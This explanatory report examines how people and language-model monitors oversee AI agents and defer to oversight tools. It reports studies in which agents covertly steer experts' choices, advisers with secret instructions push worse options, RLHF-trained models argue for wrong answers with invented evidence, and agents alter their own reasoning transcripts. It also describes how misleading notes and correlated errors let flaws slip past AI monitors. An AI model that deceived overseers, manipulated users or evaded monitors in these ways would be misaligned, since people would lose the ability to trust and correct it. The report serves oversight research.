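This experiment measures how well people oversee an agent without a tool that recommends interventions. It doesn't test whether people defer to such a tool, because the testers never saw the check's verdict. If the testers deferred to anything, it was to the agent requesting permission.

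About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. The check did equally well throughout. People may stop reading once they have approved dozens of harmless commands. But because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve things from the start.

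According to Anthropic, ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are capable of saying no. A plan is about what the user wants done, and it comes up much less often than a permission request, which may be one of dozens that day. An engineer who gets an alert every ten minutes is probably more like a user answering permission requests than one reviewing a plan.

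The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But many developers have stopped looking at permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. For those sessions, 13.6% would overestimate what people catch.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in the experiment. That matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

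Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

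### What would the testers have added to the check?

A company might want to use both, running the check first and having a person review whatever it allows. The experiment gives a rough idea of what this would achieve, since the testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that the testers approved.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
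| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A second reviewer can only help with the 116 commands that the check missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught six. Their review therefore raises the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than to 90.5%.

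Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall that large. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked routine. A reviewer is more useful if they have information that the check lacks, for example that the folder's owner phoned this morning. Someone working in an unfamiliar test environment has very little such information.

Nobody ran the version in which testers could see the verdict. Seeing it might have helped them enormously, because a tester who always followed the check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. A lot of deference would therefore have been right in this task. But testers who could overrule the check would also have overruled some of its correct verdicts. If they had overruled just one in 100 of its correct warnings, they would have let through about nine dangerous commands,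 more than the six they caught that the check had missed. Seeing the verdict might also have led them to miss some of those six.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This could be sensible despite the testers' results, because someone who reviews three such changes a week isn't tired from reviewing dozens of requests in one session and probably knows the system well. However, the testers caught only 17% even when they were fresh, so the advice depends on real reviewers being far better than the testers.

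### Critiques written by a model

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to help human reviewers by writing critiques of ChatGPT's code. To get training examples with known answers, they paid people to insert bugs into the code and describe them as a reviewer would.

People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code where ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself. The AI models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but reported some that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people helped mainly by throwing out false alarms.

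The study by McAleese and colleagues comes close to testing a recommending tool, because a critique is a diagnosis, but it doesn't propose an intervention such as suspending an agent. They warned that imaginary bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Their main results measure the quality of the finished critiques, not how often reviewers accepted a false bug that they could have ruled out by reading the code.

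The models in that study are now very old. OpenAI's developers have since built the AI code reviewer mentioned earlier, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. That tradeoff makes sense if false alarms take up the reviewers' time. But it also leaves reviewers to find more of the missed faults themselves, and CriticGPT's human partners found few faults that it had missed.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

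CriticGPT's reviewers were paid programmers who could read the code. Checking an AI is harder when it knows more about the subject than the overseer does, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. In a well-known early experiment that seemed encouraging, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone.

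In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found a less impressive explanation for some of the improvement. People could have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. Cross-examining the model doesn't seem to be what helped, because on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to be right, though they may have talked for longer about harder questions. Deferring selectively only works while people know things that the model doesn't, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

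Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that needed specialist knowledge, on which an early version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. They recruited 192 people and told them the model was right most of the time, but not always. Each participant estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, discussed the question with the model, then gave a new estimate. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

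Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times in four, for example, a loss of three percentage points in people's accuracy on its right answers would cancel a gain of nine points on its wrong ones.

In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and did their own research online to check them. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

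This result is worrying for a company that counts on its engineer to open the record of approved changes. People who expect an answer to be right may read whatever they find as confirmation. Some students in the life-support experiment did something similar when they remembered a normal nitrogen flow that they hadn't seen.

These studies test something close to deference to a recommending tool, but the participants deferred to the model they were judging. Even the guidance in the second study came from that model. An engineer with a separate tool will sometimes see it disagree with the agent and know that one of them must be wrong, but participants in *Confirmation bias* had no such signal.

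### An agent with a secret preference

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. Overseers also have to make decisions that reasonable people disagree about, such as whether to suspend an agent immediately or ask the folder's owner first. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts keep making these decisions themselves when they hand the rest of the work to an agent.

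In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested that assumption with 50 professionals in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each participant used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end its advisory programme for farms.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions they had to make along the way:

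- Measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- Adjust for differences between farms at one level, or compare how much the farms changed over time.
- Estimate the effect for all the cooperative's members, or only for the enrolled farms.
- Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

Both options were defensible each time. For each of these four decisions, and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that it was also told to switch if the data clearly pointed the other way.

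On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip therefore changed the probability of their choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from about 14% to about 86%. When participants had already taken a side and the agent then argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 7% of the time. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

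The agent could also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted the programme to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. A different measure or method could move an estimate across that threshold. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

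They describe this analysis as exploratory. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there were only about three participants for each, and a prediction based on so few people might not work as well on new ones. Still, advice could plausibly work this way. An engineer who has relied on the tool to identify which folders are sensitive and which log entries matter may not need persuading when it recommends suspending the agent.

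When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A company could similarly underestimate how much its engineers rely on a tool if it judges by their incident reports.

None of this counts as undue deference, because a proper check wouldn't have revealed a better option. The agent also wasn't a tool for recommending interventions to an overseer, because it did the analysis as well as giving advice. KIberblick lists further limits. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

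Deferring to a competent assistant can be sensible when no option is clearly better, particularly if the assistant improves the rest of the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The danger is greater when many people consult the same model. KIberblick reports that an agent with no instructions to favour any option chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten engineers each ask that agent whether to suspend first or ask first, their agreement will look like ten independent opinions but be closer to one.

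The agent's opinion may also depend on more than the evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents analysed the same numbers labelled as being about different things. The agents were most likely to conclude that a claim was true when it matched the model's prior beliefs. Good analysts use prior knowledge too, but a user who isn't told that the agent did so may think its conclusion came from the data alone.

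### When the preferred option is worse

A hidden preference does more obvious harm when one of the options is better than the others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people. The participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed each decision to have one best option and three worse ones.

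One adviser was neutral, another had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instructions along with established techniques for influencing people. The two misaligned advisers shifted people's preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the people who consulted either one called it helpful.

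This is closer to undue deference, because a better choice was available. But the participants were making personal choices, not overseeing anything. The result is mainly a reason not to judge an oversight tool by whether its users find it helpful.

Expertise might offer some protection, though the evidence is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals complete a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Participants who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress so they could break the task into parts and inspect the agent's output. The study examined delegation rather than recommendations. It also can't show that delegating caused the errors, because participants chose how much to delegate.

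In the farming study, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. The two results may be compatible. An expert can find the mistake in an invalid solution, but someone who finds nothing wrong with a defensible choice has no particular reason to consider the alternative unless they already know it exists.

### When the overseer is also a model

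If people approve nearly everything, a company may prefer a language model as the reviewer, as in auto mode. But a model can also defer to a tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that audit code using a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.

They used 916 pairs of functions written in C or C++. One function in each pair had a real security hole, and the other was the same function after someone had repaired it. The repair might add a missing check, for example that a number isn't too large for the memory set aside for it. The model had to judge whether each function was safe. Along with the code, it received notes that appeared to come from the analyser, and the researchers had fabricated some of these notes in two ways:

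- A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function contained the check that it really lacked.
- A false alarm claimed that a repaired function lacked the check that it really contained.

The model had the code, so it could have checked either claim. Liu and Gao also compared each false note with a true one about the same part of the code, which separates the effect of a wrong note from the effect of having any note. This makes their study the most direct test here of undue deference to a tool, although it is a model that defers, and the tool offers a diagnosis rather than an intervention.

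Across 11 model configurations from four companies, the two kinds of false note had very different effects. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes improved accuracy by only two points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7).

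This may be partly because the claim that a check is missing is easier to refute than the claim that it is there. The model can refute the first by finding the check, but to refute the second it has to be sure that it hasn't overlooked anything. People don't always treat alarms with the same suspicion. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, for example, would have had to leave a possibly burning engine running while they looked for other signs, whereas the model lost nothing by reading the code again.

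Now suppose a language model reviews the backup agent's actions before the engineer sees them. If a tool wrongly reports that no approval exists, the model will probably check the record and find the approval. But if the tool wrongly reports that the folder's owner approved the change, the model may accept this without checking, so the engineer gets no message and is likely to make an omission error.

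The models generally had no trouble reading the code. In an early test, Liu and Gao extracted 337 factual claims about the structure of programs from one model's reasoning, and all were correct. When the same model audited code, it overlooked or misjudged things, and sometimes gave up a correct judgement because a note contradicted it.

Turning the analyser's facts into a checklist made this model less accurate. It judged both functions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes, but in only five or six with the checklist, because it tended to declare a function safe once it had worked through the list. This is weak evidence because there were so few pairs, but people can make the same mistake with checklists.

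Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help either. The best instruction asked the model to treat the assurances as claims to verify. It improved accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the improvement didn't hold up on new ones. It worked better to have the model check each note in a separate step and then show it which notes had turned out to be false. With false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs, and it did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

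The models in these tests saw one function at a time, so they might behave differently when reviewing an agent's work on a whole system. Other experiments Liu and Gao cite suggest that the weakness can be serious in practice. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions of code changes, refined them over several attempts, and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers of the kind companies use. Thornton, however, found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models in a test with 100 samples.

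A third group found that hiding such comments from the model protected it better than telling it to distrust them. Auto mode similarly hides the agent's explanations from its classifier.

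## How does AI oversight differ from cockpits and clinics?

Few experiments have put people in charge of an AI agent, so most predictions about the engineer are based on studies of pilots, doctors and plant operators. Their work differs from the engineer's in ways that could make the older findings too optimistic. For example, the engineer's agent and oversight tool may both be language models with similar training, whereas ice on a wing has nothing in common with the display that shows it. But software also allows checks that would be impossible in flight.

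### Errors that models share

Companies now commonly use a language model to monitor an agent, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, and the monitors have become the main oversight of the agents developers use internally.

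Suppose the backup agent granted itself write access because it wrongly learned in training that backups usually need it. A tool built from the same model may have learned the same thing, in which case it would treat the change as routine and not message the engineer. An icing display can also be wrong, but its errors don't have the same cause as the icing it is meant to detect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are usually right will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so their measure, CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond that:

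CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models with those accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. With unrelated mistakes, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so each model shares more than half of its mistakes with the other. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.)

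Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered hard questions correctly, without an answer key. The judges passed more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because more accurate models should pass more often and also tend to resemble accurate judges. When the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

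They also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern from a separate analysis. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake.

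The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turns such a correlation into a rate of shared mistakes. If two models are wrong at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are both wrong at this rate:

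*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 4.8% of cases (0.64% from chance overlap plus 4.12% from the correlation). One judge would repeat about 60 of every 100 mistakes the other made, compared with eight if their errors were unrelated.

Buying the tool from a different company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models that anyone can download. Choosing the two from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4%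 to 8.9%. This can happen because a partner that makes different mistakes, but more of them, can leave the number of errors they share unchanged. Even a different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a separate type of AI judge.

All these studies had models answer questions, assess claims or grade responses, which differs from monitoring an agent's commands. An oversight tool has a narrower job than the agent and can work from a written policy, so it might catch a mistaken change the agent made midway through a long task. Shared errors probably matter most when the answer depends on background knowledge, such as whether a backup needs write access.

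When models share errors, the lack of a recommendation from the tool is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and the engineer is more likely to make an omission error. A second tool that also recommends suspending the agent provides less confirmation than it seems to. The engineer may not catch these shared errors, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated check.

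### Advice shaped to win approval

Training a language model on people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, whereas an icing display's wrong readings don't become more convincing with time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. This training rewards a wrong answer that looks right as much as a correct one.

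*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to check. The researchers tried two sources of feedback for the reading task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

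| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. With the feedback in the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They didn't put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

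After training, the reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some of its faulty programs passed all of those tests, whereas before training its faulty programs typically failed the first one.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. So the problem seems to have been the original reward rather than training itself. The short time limits probably made people easier to mislead, but an engineer with six other alerts to handle is under similar time pressure.

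Later research supports parts of this explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made readers more confident without being more accurate, so a model trained on approval could gain it by writing more. In 2026 experiments by Tan and colleagues, a small model became less accurate when a badly designed reward favored wrong answers. Neither result shows that today's oversight tools have learned to mislead engineers. Developers also now train models on many problems with checkable answers, which is closer to the version that misled people least.

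Recommended interventions are harder to train that way, because a company can't observe what would have happened if the engineer had chosen differently. It can easily record which recommendations the engineer accepted, but training the tool on those records would reward "Suspend the agent and restore the settings" every time the engineer clicked it, even when the folder's owner had approved the change. The tool could then learn to add whatever details make engineers less likely to open the record.

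In that case, the older experiments would underestimate how often people follow wrong advice. The students who caught the life-support aid's mistakes had spent longer on readings that didn't fit its diagnosis. The aid only named the fault and the repair, but a language model can also give reasons to dismiss such readings.

### Cases the overseer can't check

Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the pilots in the icing simulator could feel the aircraft shake. The engineer can check the change to the customer folder almost as well, by taking a minute to look at the record of approved changes. But suppose the agent has rewritten much of the backup program, and the tool warns with 80% confidence that the new version weakens the encryption. Checking that could take a specialist several days, so the engineer has to follow or dismiss the warning without knowing whether it is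 true.

Clinicians are often in this position, since they may not learn the right diagnosis until much later, if at all. Medical experiments may therefore be a better guide to such cases than experiments in which people could look at another gauge.

Checking AI systems may also get harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models it tests before release, some faster than its researchers had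 expected.

The Chinese news site ifeng reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But many of the techniques are new, and according to the primer, researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

If evidence becomes scarcer, undue deference could appear to decline while decisions get worse, because following wrong advice that nobody could have checked doesn't count as undue. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong recommendations, of which the engineer could check 80. The engineer follows half of those 80 and all of the other 20, for a total of 60, 40 of them unduly. If the engineer can later check only 40 and still follows half of those and all of the rest, the total rises to 80, but only 20 count as undue deference. A company that tracked only undue deference would think its oversight had improved. It should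 also count the recommendations its engineers had no way to check.

### Evidence that software makes easier to get

An agent's commands leave a log, so a reviewer can later see what evidence the engineer had when deciding. This makes it possible to identify undue deference in real work, which is much harder when a pilot's evidence was a vibration in the controls. The company should keep the log where the agent can't change it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators of a 2026 incident at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, but that the agents had altered parts of some of them.

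The company can also show a past case to many engineers without putting any records at risk. Some engineers could see a correct recommendation, some a wrong one and some none, which would provide the comparison missing from the mammography experiment. The company could collect far more decisions than most of the older experiments did. A researcher needs nearly 400 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in commission errors from 40% to 50%. A large company could plausibly collect that many, although it would need more if each engineer judged several cases.

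Simulated faults are plentiful, but a tool that catches them may still miss real ones. Researchers used a model's internal activity to detect flawed programs it had been deliberately trained to write, with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.993. When Wen and colleagues later tried a similar method on faulty programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to deceive, it did little better than chance. A company that tested its tool only on planted faults could overestimate how well it catches real ones.

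Companies can also run several tools on the same log and have the engineer look at cases where they disagree. Shared errors limit how much this helps. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth when their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

By this measure, GPT, Claude and Grok together count as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weaker models may be more useful for raising disagreements than for outvoting stronger ones.

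Some shared errors are detectable even when the tools agree. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody checking them knows the right answer. The company could do the same with "The folder's owner approved this change" and "The folder's owner did not approve this change."

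This check works only when the models contradict themselves. If they both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their agreement looks the same as two correct answers. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors. The engineer would still need the record of approved changes to find the rest.

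### Which findings carry over?

The table applies these differences to the main findings about people and automation. The ratings are judgements, since few researchers have tested the findings on people who oversee AI agents.

| Finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People often follow wrong recommendations | Likely | Students, pilots and doctors all did so, and training on approval could make wrong advice more convincing. |
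| People miss problems when the tool gives no warning | Likely | A tool that shares the agent's errors will tend to be silent when the agent is wrong. |
| A poor reviewer can make a good tool's decisions worse | Likely | This follows from the formula for joint accuracy, and experiments with AI have found it too. |
| Skills fade when people stop using them | Likely | Human memory works the same way in any job, but the rate may differ from that in flying. |
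| A wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong diagnosis | Uncertain | The older experiments disagree, and the answer seems to depend on the task. |
| Seeing a tool fail makes people check more carefully | Uncertain | The experiment lasted about two hours, and a language model's next mistake may look nothing like its last. |
| Experience protects people from wrong advice | Uncertain | It helped radiologists, but agents may do work that even experienced overseers can't check. |
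| Accurate stated confidence improves decisions | Doubtful | The results were mixed even with accurate numbers, and language models are often overconfident. |
| People follow a particular share of wrong advice, such as 65% | Doubtful | The share varied widely with the task, the tool's error rate and the cost of checking. |

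## Which designs and checks reduce undue deference?

Researchers have tested several ways to stop people from following wrong recommendations. Most of those that work make people less willing to follow the tool in general, so people also reject more of its good advice. A company choosing between them has to consider both effects, the time each measure takes, and whether engineers will tolerate it.

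### Deciding before seeing the advice

One option is for the tool to hide its recommendation until the engineer has made a decision. The tool would report that the agent had given the backup account write access to customer records, and prompt the engineer for a decision. It would then show "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence" and let the engineer reconsider. Having to decide first gives the engineer a reason to open the record of approved changes, which they might skip if they only had to agree.

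Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people to make them think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The ordinary designs showed people its suggestion and an explanation straight away, while the forcing designs made them either decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

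| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones. This drop offset most of the gain from following fewer wrong suggestions.

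The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation may be no better than making them wait 30 seconds for it. People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so if a company let its engineers vote on the design, they might well choose one that works less well in those cases.

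Experts may be reluctant to change an answer once they have given it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's opinion from the start, while the others had to record their own answers first. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's opinion. That was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it.

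Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion made the radiologists less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its opinion from the start. When the AI was right, those who decided first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. These differences are small and uncertain. If they are real, deciding first caused more errors than it prevented, because the AI was right about 94% of the time. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, so deciding first took no extra time.

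*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into participants' judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Another approach is to ask people questions about the AI's proposals. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

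People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than people with what-if questions but not significantly fewer than people with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback, so the study only weakly supports them. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often.

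For the engineer, such a question might be "This diagnosis assumes that nobody approved the change. Is that right?" It would prompt the right check, but an engineer who saw it on every message would probably learn to click past it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The company could save the question for interventions where a mistake would do serious harm, and skip it when customer records seem to be leaking.

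### Training with a tool that fails

Engineers can also learn from experience that the tool makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied 23 engineering students using the life-support simulation described earlier. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

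In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and gave one wrong diagnosis. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice before the situation became critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. But 74% of the students made a commission error by accepting the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

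Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn which of a tool's functions to distrust. This is sensible because a tool may be good at detecting problems and bad at diagnosing them, but it means that experiencing one kind of failure in training won't prepare people for another.

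The engineer's training should therefore include at least three kinds of failure:

- The agent makes an unauthorised change and the tool says nothing.
- The tool recommends suspending the agent over a change that the folder's owner approved.
- The diagnosis is right but the remedy is bad, because other jobs already depend on the new settings.

Engineers could do this training in the same safe copy of the system where they practise without the tool. It would take each of them a few hours. Both experiments were small, and the one with missed faults tested people on the same day they were trained, so the company would have to find out for itself how often to repeat the training. It should also check that the training doesn't make engineers reject more good advice.

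### Evidence for several options

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem, because people who see one tend to fixate on it. Good decision makers look for evidence for and against each possibility, so Miller proposes tools that supply this evidence and leave the choice to the person. These tools would suit decisions that are fairly important, don't come up often and leave enough time to explore the options.

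For the engineer, such a tool might show this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent and restore the settings | The task doesn't mention write access. | The backup will fail again tonight. |
| Ask the folder's owner first | The owner knows whether the change was intended. | The agent keeps its access in the meantime. |
| Let the backup finish | The owner approved the change this morning. | A backup normally only needs to read. |

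The engineer would see the approval without having to look for it, provided the tool had read the record.

Miller's paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it, and two experiments that did had conflicting results. Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw an AI's answer, while others saw the evidence for and against all three prices but not the AI's answer. The AI was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

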